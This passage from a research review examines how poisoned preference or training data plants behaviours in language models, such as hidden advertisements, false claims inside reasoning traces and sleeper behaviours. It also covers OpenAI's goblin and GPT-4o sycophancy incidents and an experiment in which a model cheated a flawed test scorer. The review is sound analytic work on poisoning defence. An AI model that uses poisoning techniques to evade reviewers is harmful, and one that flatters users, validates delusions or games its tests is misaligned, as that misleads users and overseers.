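The single poisoned task was summarising product reviews. Chaudhari and colleagues also checked for leakage to closely related tasks, such as summarising film reviews or descriptions of food, and again found none. Testing related tasks is a stronger check of confinement than testing randomly chosen ones. In another teacher-student pair, leakage reached 0.2%. The tests used 500 prompts, and a true leakage rate of 0.6% would produce no hits in about one test in 20, so the zeros don't rule out rare leakage.

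When the poison covered several tasks, the advertisements reached tasks that neither model had trained on. The teacher had twice as many poisoned examples in this run, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But tripling the amount of poison in the single-task attack didn't make the advertisements spread to other tasks, which suggests that the variety of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of examples.

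The jump from teacher to student arose partly because a much higher share of the student's training examples contained advertisements. If the teacher advertised in 69.2% of its answers to the student's training prompts, as it did in the tests, about 3,460 of the student's 5,000 examples contained an advertisement, up from a poison ratio of 0.5% in the teacher's training data. In the single-task attack, the teacher would have put advertisements in about 350 examples, or 7%, all from one task.

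This matters for preference data because developers often train models on answers that other models wrote. A developer who finds little spillover in one model can't assume that a second model trained on its answers will also show little. In one of the pairings that Chaudhari and colleagues tested, the teacher advertised in only 1.6% of its answers on unseen tasks, but its student did so in 46.8%.

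### Poison hidden in another subject's reasoning

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, seems to contradict the finding of no leakage. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues poisoned *reasoning traces*, the written-out steps that some models produce before their final answer. In a set of 1,000 examples, they altered the traces of ten chemistry problems but left the questions and final answers unchanged. After three passes over the data, the model recommended a particular privacy product in 69.0% of its answers to questions about online privacy.

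The attackers first generated reasoning about privacy questions, with the product worked into it, and then merged that reasoning into the chemistry traces. The training set therefore contained text about privacy and the product, though no privacy questions. The model only had to extend the recommendation to a new kind of prompt, not to a new subject, so it would be misleading to count this as a behaviour learned in chemistry that spread to privacy.

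Success also depended on what the attackers tried to plant. When they tried to make the model overstate how much anonymity such products provide, it did so in 22.0% of answers. A similar attempt to plant a false idea about chemistry through chemistry problems succeeded in 43.0%. Advertising was less sensitive to the change of subject. A fictional chemistry textbook promoted through chemistry problems appeared in 79.0% of answers to questions about study materials.

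The textbook never appeared in answers to 100 questions on other topics, such as physics and mathematics. So the two papers agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, a planted advertisement stayed close to the subject of the poisoned text, even when that text was inside an answer to an unrelated question.

A supplier of preference data could hide a passage in the preferred answer in the same way, and DPO could train the model to produce it if the rejected answer lacked it. A voter would first have to get the model to write such a passage. In either case, a reviewer who sorts records by the prompt's subject, or checks only the final answers, would miss the poison.

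### What differs between the studies

The studies that found broad changes in character mostly tested for rung 4, where the model shows a different behaviour from the one in its training data. PoisonForge and the advertising experiments tested for rung 3, where the planted behaviour appears on a new subject. A model trained on insecure code would probably pass PoisonForge's word search, and nobody knows how PoisonForge's models would answer the open questions used to detect emergent misalignment. Only the two attacks in the 2025 advertising study come close to changing one thing at a time.

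| Study | Content of the narrow data | Clean data | Passes | What the testers counted | Result away from the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, as in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | Insecure code, or material from one field | None in the basic design | Varies; the effect tends to appear after the model has learned the task | Misaligned answers to open questions | 27–35% in three models; consistent in only 2 of 12 others |
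| Ye and colleagues | About 150 ordinary-looking examples, chosen for their side effects | None | The same recipe for every dataset | One of eight chosen behaviours, scored by a language model | A measurable rise for 6,575 datasets |
| Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), several tasks | Advertisements in 50 examples | 99.5% | 10 | The company's name | 5.6% in the teacher, 33.4% in the student |
| Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), one task | Advertisements in 25 examples | 99.75% | 10 | The company's name | 0.0% in both |
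| Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) | Privacy advertising inside ten chemistry traces | 99% | 3 | Recommendations of the product | 69.0% on privacy questions |
| Sun and colleagues | A planted word in ten examples of one writing task | 99% | 6 | The planted word or category | 0.47% on average, 6.6% at most |

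## Has narrow feedback changed a deployed model's behaviour elsewhere?

Commercial training is more complicated than these experiments because many rewards act on a model at once, and developers may train the next model on its answers. OpenAI has described two accidental effects of feedback in such a system. Its recent models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which the company traced to a reward meant for one optional personality. A year earlier, an update that used votes from ChatGPT users made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

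Nobody poisoned the data in either case. The goblin case is fairly good evidence that a habit rewarded in one context spread to others. The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence of spread because users vote on conversations of every kind, but it shows that a developer's usual tests can miss a harmful change that those votes helped cause.

### From one personality to the whole of ChatGPT

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt to their conversations. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality instructed the model to act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI also used a reward during reinforcement learning to encourage that style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this reward unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them.

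The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked to include creature words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find these increases especially alarming.

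The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. A third of all mentions still came from conversations without the personality.

To find the cause, OpenAI took answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The Nerdy reward was higher for answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI also tracked mentions of the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

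OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 then used them more than GPT-5.4 had, although it launched without that personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics.

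OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the model's answers become training examples, and those examples make the word more common again. Chaudhari and colleagues saw a similar effect in the laboratory when planted advertisements became more widespread in a student model trained on a poisoned teacher's answers. But OpenAI doesn't report how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from reused answers, and the Nerdy reward may also have been active for part of that model's training.

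When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it added an instruction not to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the system prompt. Readers found it on GitHub before OpenAI had explained it. Such an instruction can suppress a habit without removing it from the model.

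### Did the Nerdy reward cause the spread?

The comparison with and without the prompt is the best evidence in OpenAI's account, because counts from live conversations also depend on what people ask. Users who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games, and once the goblins became a joke, people probably started asking about them. Tracking mentions during training should largely avoid this problem if OpenAI used the same questions throughout. Mentions also grew in equal proportion in both conditions, as one would expect if the same parameters produced the words in each.

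But a large relative increase can be a very small absolute one. Suppose the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 2% to 10% with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.025% to 0.125% without it. Both rates grew fivefold, but without the prompt only one more answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI gives no absolute rates. It also doesn't give confidence intervals or say how many answers it sampled.

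The audit of rewards has a similar gap, because OpenAI publishes neither the number of datasets nor the average difference in score. A reward with no preference should favour creature words in about half of the datasets. Sixteen datasets out of 21 would give 76.2%, and a result at least that high would happen by chance about once in 75 audits. The same percentage from 160 datasets out of 210 would be far stronger evidence. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the creature words themselves.

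The evidence mainly lacks a control model trained without the Nerdy reward. If some other reward or batch of data favoured creature words everywhere, mentions would rise with and without the prompt, as OpenAI observed. OpenAI says the Nerdy reward stood out immediately from the others in its audit, which counts against this explanation. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, so if future models stop mentioning goblins, that alone won't show which measure worked.

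Evidence also suggests that the habit is older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a linguistics blog post, dates the first "gremlin" in its writer's own chats to November 2024, with GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to March 2025. The post suggests that the habit may have come from text on Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins. These are one person's conversations, but OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started earlier.

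OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT instead of clustering in one personality. This argument isn't strong, because a prompt that asks for playful language will draw out playful words regardless of where the model learned them. The increase during training is harder to explain by internet text alone. Most likely the model already used these words occasionally and the reward made them much more common.

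Outside evidence is stronger for the habit of mentioning creatures than for its cause. Bowman's *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a statement from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, that its traffic showed the pattern in GPT models. Arena added no instruction against mentioning creatures, so its users saw GPT-5.5 without the restraint OpenAI had put on Codex.

Most of Bowman's tests, run before OpenAI published its explanation, produced no mention of goblins. GPT-5.5 mentioned none in ten answers when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. He took this as evidence against the idea that training on human feedback had caused the habit. Ten answers are too few for that conclusion, because a model that mentions goblins in one answer out of 20 would still mention none in ten answers about 60% of the time.

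His results also show that a direct question can lead a tester to pick out the wrong model. When he asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did.

### A controlled version of the goblin case

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran some of the missing controls on small open models. They fine-tuned the models on thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt for every example, and then counted mentions of goblins under other system prompts.

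One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Goblin mentions trained under this prompt were mostly confined to it, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the mentions spread much more. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others.

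So a nerdy prompt does not by itself make a habit spread, which seems to be evidence against OpenAI's explanation. But the result changed when the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. The table gives averages over three distinctive prompts.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the distinctive prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the distinctive prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
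| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the distinctive prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The gap between 0.4% and 68.0% overstates the effect of the second round of training, because the first round had already raised mentions under other prompts to 46.4%. The second round still added about 22 percentage points in contexts where it had supplied no examples. The same training had almost no effect in those contexts on a model without the earlier habit.

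This is consistent with ChatGPT already having a slight tendency to mention goblins before the Nerdy reward strengthened it. Reused answers could have had a similar effect if OpenAI trained on them without the Nerdy prompt, though the company doesn't say whether it did. The comparison is loose because the models in the experiment mentioned goblins in nearly half of their answers after the first round, surely far more often than ChatGPT ever did, and they learned by imitation instead of from rewards.

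In a second experiment, which did use rewards, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems, always under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. The scoring program had a flaw that let the model pass by writing its own meaningless test. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under the programmer prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. The untrained model never cheated.

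A reward given under one system prompt can therefore change behaviour under others almost completely. The problems were all of the same kind, so this is evidence of spread between system prompts but not between subjects. OpenAI similarly reports mentions of goblins outside the personality in which they had been rewarded, but it doesn't say how much the subjects of those conversations differed from the ones in training.

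### The update that users liked

The GPT-4o case began with feedback from ordinary users. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes a model that went beyond flattery to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge people to act impulsively.

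The update combined several changes, including the reward based on users' votes and changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

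Most of the tests before release went well. The model generally scored well on the company's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in *A/B tests*, which give some users the new model and compare their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

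Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI says that hands-on testing raised concerns about tone and style, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged".

Press reports describe a clearer warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* adds that the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts differ on what the testers said but agree that A/B results outweighed their doubts.

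OpenAI monitored the new model over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that it wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a rollback that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

### How much was due to the votes?

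OpenAI is tentative about the votes' role, calling its findings an early assessment and writing that each change "may have played a part". Neither post reports a comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model trained without the vote reward, so the votes' effect can't be isolated. The posts also don't give the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update, so the size of the change in behaviour is unknown.

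It's also doubtful that the behaviour spread from a narrow context. If people upvote agreeable answers about their poems, health and business plans, a model can learn to be agreeable on each subject separately. The case looks more like poison with no trigger, applied across the whole range of prompts. The bias also came from tendencies that many users share, so it is poor evidence that a few hundred malicious votes could have a comparable effect.

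Controlled research supports parts of the explanation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim and others fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, while scores on standard benchmarks held steady. This is a better example of far transfer than the GPT-4o update, because training for tone also made the models less accurate.

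The same review describes experiments by Cheng and others with 2,405 people. Advice that validated the participants made them less willing to repair personal conflicts, but they rated the validating assistants higher. An A/B test that measures how much users like a model could therefore favour a sycophantic one, as OpenAI's seems to have done.

OpenAI may already have the models it needs to measure how much the votes contributed. It normally tests each proposed change separately before combining them, so it presumably had a version of GPT-4o with the vote reward and none of the other changes. Running a sycophancy test on that version, the model from before the update and the fully updated model would show how much the votes did by themselves. Testing another version with every change except the vote reward would show whether the other changes could have caused the problem on their own.

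## Why does some poison spread while some stays confined?

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on a vote about an olive oil answer also changes its answers to other questions, at least slightly. These side effects were large in some experiments and barely detectable in others.

Whether poison spreads probably depends largely on how strongly training on one prompt affects responses to another, and on whether clean data counteract the effect. The behaviour's starting rate also matters, because the same training influence is much more visible in a common behaviour than in a rare one. These factors explain less about emergent misalignment. As a side effect, DPO can also make a model behave worse even when none of the labels are poisoned.

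### How training on one prompt changes another answer

Let $g(x,y)$ again be the direction in which the parameters move to make answer $y$ to prompt $x$ likelier. After a small training step of size $\eta$ in that direction, the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\; g(x',y')\cdot g(x,y).$$

The dot product is the *gradient overlap*. It is large when the same parameter changes make both answers more likely. If it is zero, training on the first answer doesn't affect the second, and if it is negative, training on the first makes the second less likely.

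Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this effect into three factors: the model's current probabilities for the second prompt, the similarity of the two examples as the network processes them, and the size and direction of the error on the training example. In their illustration, training a handwritten-digit classifier on a picture of a 4 also makes it slightly more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the network processes the two digits similarly. The training has little effect on how it classifies digits that look different.

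They then tuned language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference examples and tracked the likelihood of various answers to 500 of the prompts. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers at first made paraphrases of those answers more likely too, while scrambled versions of the same words became less likely throughout training. Under DPO, paraphrases of preferred answers lost likelihood more slowly than paraphrases of rejected ones. These results are good evidence that training transfers to similar answers, but the experiment didn't test whether behaviour changed on distant subjects.

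Ren and Sutherland found that during imitation training, the preferred answer to one training question also became more likely as a reply to other, unrelated questions in the training set. They suggest that this may be why tuned models sometimes answer a question with facts or phrases that belong in the answer to another. A planted claim might spread in the same way.

The formula is accurate only for one small step, because the gradients change during training. However, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. It also proves that two examples influence each other equally for a single step. So if training on cooking questions affects answers about running, the reverse should also hold.

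### Why consistent poison adds up

A single false label has a simple effect in the model that Yang and colleagues study, where a weighted sum of features determines each answer's probability. Let $\Delta\psi$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and $m$ the amount by which training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities. An honest pair pushes the parameters by

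$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Delta\psi,$$

and the same pair with its label reversed pushes them by

$$-\beta\,\sigma(\beta m)\,\Delta\psi.$$

Because $\sigma(\beta m)+\sigma(-\beta m)=1$, reversing the label always changes the push by exactly $-\beta\,\Delta\psi$. For example, if the model agrees with the honest label and $\beta m = 1$, the honest pair would have pushed with a strength of $0.27\beta$, while the reversed pair pushes with a strength of $0.73\beta$ in the opposite direction, for a total change of $\beta$. In a real network the two weights still add to 1, but the difference between the answers' gradients replaces $\Delta\psi$, and that difference changes during training.

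The effect of many false labels depends on how far their pushes point in the same direction. Suppose that each reversal shifts the gradient by at most $B$, and that the cosine of the angle between any two shifts is at most $\mu$. Yang and colleagues show that $K$ reversals can then shift the gradient by no more than

$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}.$$

For 200 reversals, the limit is about $14B$ if the shifts are at right angles, $142B$ if $\mu$ is 0.5, and $200B$ if they point the same way. Two hundred votes for the same false claim probably cause shifts in similar directions, so most of their effect adds up.

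Random mistakes, by contrast, weaken the training signal without changing its average direction, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If annotators reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random, the average signal is $1-2\varepsilon$ times as strong as with honest labels, so reversing a quarter of them halves it. The mistakes also add noise, but this matters less in a large dataset because it grows only with the square root of the number of records, while the signal grows in proportion to that number.

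*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a version of this for DPO and related methods. If the data are plentiful and the two kinds of example form tight, well-separated clusters, the model's error on new pairs stays close to zero until the noise rate $\varepsilon$ is nearly 50%. Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B support this. Of two datasets, accuracy held up to a higher noise rate on the one where the model's representations of the two kinds of statement were further apart.

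This tolerance of noise offers little reassurance about poison. Im and Li expect more harm when someone chooses the worst possible records to corrupt, though they don't prove a bound for that case. Noise can also be low overall but high on one subject. Two hundred malicious votes on a subject are only 2% of a dataset of 10,000 votes, but they are all of the data on that subject if nobody else votes on it.

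### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how overlap, starting rates and clean data interact. Suppose a chatbot recommends an unrequested product in 1% of its answers on every subject, and poisoned votes reward this in answers about cooking. The *log-odds* of a behaviour with rate $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or about −4.6 at 1%. The poison raises the log-odds for cooking by 4. The overlap between any two subjects is 0.36, so a change in the log-odds for one changes the log-odds for the other by 36% as much.

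| Subject | Before tuning | Poison on cooking | Poison on cooking, clean data on running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1% | 36% | 25% |
| Running | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Travel | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |

Without clean data, the log-odds for running and travel rise by $0.36\times4=1.44$, which takes both rates to about 4%. To bring running back to 1%, clean examples must lower its log-odds by 1.44. Because of the overlap, they also lower the log-odds for cooking and travel by $0.36\times1.44\approx0.52$, which weakens the attack on its target and partly protects travel, even though none of the clean examples are about travel.

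Clean data on many subjects protect the uncovered ones far better. Suppose the clean examples cover 20 subjects and return them all to 1%. Each subject needs a direct push of only 0.18, because it also benefits from the clean examples on the other 19. The rate for travel, which is still uncovered, falls to 1.1%, and the rate for cooking falls to 13%. This result resembles the low spillover in PoisonForge, whose clean examples covered 20 tasks.

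Clean examples suppress a poisoned behaviour only if it has already spread to their topic. Training on an answer that shows the behaviour changes its log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the current rate of the behaviour, while training on an ordinary answer changes them in proportion to $-p$. Suppose the rates are 36% for cooking and 4% for running. Another poisoned cooking example pushes running up by $0.36\times0.64\approx0.23$, while a clean running example pushes it down by 0.04. Six clean examples per poisoned one would hold the rate for running at about 4%, and 100 would hold it below 0.4%.

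A real model would have a different overlap for each pair of subjects, and some could be negative. The example also reduces the behaviour to a single rate, so it can't represent a model that changes in ways nobody is measuring.

### The same push looks different at different starting rates

Adding $s$ to the log-odds of a behaviour multiplies its odds by $e^s$. When a behaviour is rare, its odds are almost equal to its rate, so the same shift multiplies any low rate by about the same factor. For example, a shift of 1.44 multiplies the odds by 4.2. It raises a rate of 1% to about 4% and a rate of 0.01% to about 0.04%, but a rate of 50% only to 81%.

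This helps us interpret OpenAI's report that mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. If both rates were low, the two shifts in log-odds were nearly equal, and the overlap between the two conditions was close to 1. In the worked example, by contrast, the rate grew 36-fold for cooking and fourfold for travel.

The starting rate may also explain part of Zhao and colleagues' results. Training under a distinctive prompt left goblin mentions under other prompts at 0.4% in a fresh model but raised them from 46.4% to 68.0% in one that already had the habit. That increase is 0.9 in log-odds, and the same shift would raise a rate of 0.16% to 0.4%. Training may therefore have shifted the log-odds by similar amounts in both models, but confirming this would require measuring the fresh model's starting rate.

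Studies that count a rare word will tend to find little spread for the same reason. If a planted word normally appears in one answer in 100,000, a shift of 4 makes it about 55 times as common, which is still only one answer in about 1,800. A test of 500 prompts would usually find no instances. Flattery and careless advice start out more common, so the same shift would be much easier to see. But starting rates probably don't explain emergent misalignment, because ordinary chatbots also seldom give openly harmful answers to harmless questions.

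### Shared characters

One explanation for broad side effects is that models have internal features that represent kinds of speaker. A model trained on internet text may have learned that someone who hides a flaw in a program is also likely to give malicious advice about money. Rewarding hidden flaws could then strengthen a feature that affects both behaviors. This *persona* explanation is compatible with gradient overlap, because a shared feature could produce a large overlap between prompts about different subjects.

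Some of the evidence fits this well. Individually harmless facts that match Hitler's biography led a model to adopt his persona, which seems to be the only link between those facts and its other misaligned answers. Aden-Ali and colleagues argue that training on selected pairs acts like a system prompt, which also fits because many system prompts describe a character.

This explanation predicts that poison spreads when the rewarded behaviour suggests a particular type of speaker. Inserting the word "Guatemala" into poems suggests nothing about the writer, so it should stay confined, but hiding a security flaw might spread. A false headline is harder to classify, since it could suggest either a dishonest speaker or an honest speaker in a world where the headline is true.

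However, a single "bad character" feature doesn't explain the varied misbehaviour that Domingues and colleagues found, or why superficial properties of the training data mattered so much in the experiments by Rao and colleagues. There is also little direct evidence that poisoned votes strengthen "bad character" features.

### General rules can be easier to learn than narrow ones

A second explanation is that poison spreads when the training data don't penalise spreading. To recommend a product only in answers about cooking, a model has to learn both the recommendation and the condition. If every training example is about cooking, learning the condition doesn't improve the model's score, so it may learn the general rule "recommend a product". If the data also include 1,000 clean examples on other subjects, a model that recommended a product in half of its answers to those prompts would add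 about 0.69 to the imitation loss on each example, which it could avoid by learning the condition.

*Contrast data* are examples that show where a behaviour should be absent. They may explain why the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated user feedback manipulated only susceptible users. The other 98% of users gave it many examples in which manipulation earned no reward. Contrast data could also explain why Fu and colleagues' models learned a boundary between years, since the clean examples showed normal behaviour on one side of it.

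Clean examples probably confine poison best when their topics are close to the target topic. If poisoned data teach a model to recommend products when discussing cooking, clean examples about travel would teach it not to do so when discussing travel. But those examples would fit a rule covering all food and drink just as well as a rule covering only cooking. Only clean examples about other food and drink topics, such as restaurants or wine, would distinguish the two rules. An attacker who wants to stay hidden could add such examples.

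Feng and colleagues found that low-rank adapters can strengthen hidden preferences, which also fits this explanation. But the goblin experiments by Zhao and colleagues are hard to reconcile with it. Their training included no contrast data, so if the general rule were always easier to learn, the habit should have spread beyond the distinctive prompt, but it mostly stayed confined to that prompt.

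A habit plausibly stays confined when a distinctive prompt gives the model a strong signal to attach it to, even if nothing penalises the habit elsewhere. If so, the gradients for answers under that prompt would overlap little with those for answers under other prompts, so training on the first would have little effect on the second.

### Probability can move to answers nobody preferred

Under DPO, the preferred answer's probability can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and they found it sometimes goes to answers with the opposite meaning.

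Each run of their simplest experiment used one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-word answers. They first trained each model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

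Whether poison spreads depends on how the model represents words. The model stores a list of numbers for each word and scores the word by comparing that list with its internal summary of the text so far. DPO moves the summary in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list. For example, suppose the first number in each list measures how negative the word is and the second measures how ordinary it is as a reply.

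| Word | Stored numbers | Starting probability | Change in score for a small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 85% | +0.5 |
| Never | (1.5, 0) | 5% | −0.75 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 10% | +1.5 |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1), so training moves the summary towards words that are ordinary replies but not negative, which describes "Yes" better than "No". A word's probability rises only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average, which is 0.54 here. "Yes" therefore gains probability and "No" loses it, even though "No" was the preferred reply. The DPO loss still falls because the gap between "No" and "Never" widens.

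Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. They had two chatbots write pairs of answers to unsafe requests and labelled refusals as better than harmful answers. When both answers were refusals, as they were for over 70% of the requests, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on new requests. This data was not poisoned, so a tester who found such a fall after training on poisoned data would need to compare the model with one trained the same way on clean data to tell whether the poison had caused it.

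The effect was worst when the two answers were similar inside the model. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the sums of the model's internal summaries over all positions in the preferred and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the score

$$h^+\!\cdot h^- - \|h^+\|^2.$$

They sorted two public preference datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. On UltraFeedback, one of the two, training on groups with higher scores always lowered the likelihood of the preferred answers more, while the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted the drop. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

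Ren and Sutherland describe a related *squeezing effect*, which begins when training lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and training pushes down the rarest. A large step can change the probabilities to about 88%, 11% and 0.2%. The 19% answer becomes less likely even though no one rejected it, because most of the gain goes to the answer that was already the most likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds this effect when the model already gave the rejected answer a very low probability.

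Ren and Sutherland reduced the squeezing effect by first training the model to imitate both the preferred and rejected answers. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won up to 69% of comparisons with a model that had skipped this step. This step would be risky on poisoned data, because it would also train the model to imitate the planted answers directly.

Displacement could help explain why Wu and colleagues' Qwen model ranked almost every planted answer higher but wrote few such answers itself. The two answers in each pair contained similar information, which might have given them a high similarity score. Displacement can't yet explain the experiments in which a user's votes trained Zephyr-7B, because those mostly used KTO, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether KTO has the same problem. Displacement also isn't inevitable under DPO, since one of Fu and colleagues' models inserted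 Starbucks into almost all triggered answers.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

| Explanation | More clean data on other subjects | More poison | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient overlap | Less spread to those subjects, and somewhat less to uncovered ones | Log-odds rise together on all overlapping subjects | Depends on the overlap in each model |
| Shared characters | Little protection unless the data contradict the character | Side effects grow as the character strengthens | More spread, if larger models represent characters better |
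| Easier general rules | Strong confinement once the data penalise the general rule | Variety matters more than number | Unclear, because they can learn either rule more easily |
| Likelihood displacement | No protection if the clean pairs contain very similar answers | More displacement with longer training | No clear trend |

The evidence on whether clean data confines poison is mixed. Poison stayed confined in PoisonForge, which used plenty of clean data, and spread in studies of emergent misalignment, which usually use none. This contrast fits both gradient overlap and easier general rules, but the two kinds of study also planted different behaviours, which could account for it. Hilel and colleagues claim that ordinary feedback helps poison generalise, which would contradict both explanations, but their own forced-choice figures are evidence for the opposite.

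Gradient overlap is most useful for predicting the effect of dose. If each poisoned example adds a similar amount to the log-odds of a rare behaviour, the logarithm of its rate should rise linearly with the amount of poison, as Fu and colleagues found. This would also explain why their formula eventually gives rates above 100%, since a rate whose log-odds rise linearly levels off below that limit.

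Other results on dose fit less well. In the advertising experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, the variety of poisoned tasks seemed to matter more than the number of examples. Gradient overlap can account for some of this, since an example changes the model less once the model has learned it, but the idea that general rules are easier to learn predicts it more directly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, however, models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned. If the general rule were always easier, they should have learned it first, so this result is evidence against that idea.

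The evidence on how model size affects spread is mixed. Im and Li found that a model with 3 billion parameters separated the two kinds of statement less clearly than one with 8 billion, and was less robust to random label noise. If larger models also separate subjects more clearly, poison should spread less in them. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with over 200 billion parameters, which fits the persona explanation better. The effect of size also differed between the model families that Fu and colleagues tested, so a developer can't safely infer a large model's behaviour from tests on a small one.

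## Does an injected behaviour survive later training?

Most experiments so far tested a model straight after the poisoned tuning. A commercial model usually goes through more training before anyone uses it, including supervised examples, preference votes and reinforcement learning. Any of these rounds might weaken or remove a planted behaviour.

Injected behaviours sometimes survive later training. Clean supervised training cut one planted behaviour from 100% of triggered prompts to 7%, but two further stages of clean training left another almost unchanged. The behaviours that lasted best depended on triggers that probably never appeared in the clean data. Researchers planted nearly all of these behaviours through pre-training text or example answers, so the evidence on poisoned preference data is indirect.

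### Sleeper Agents

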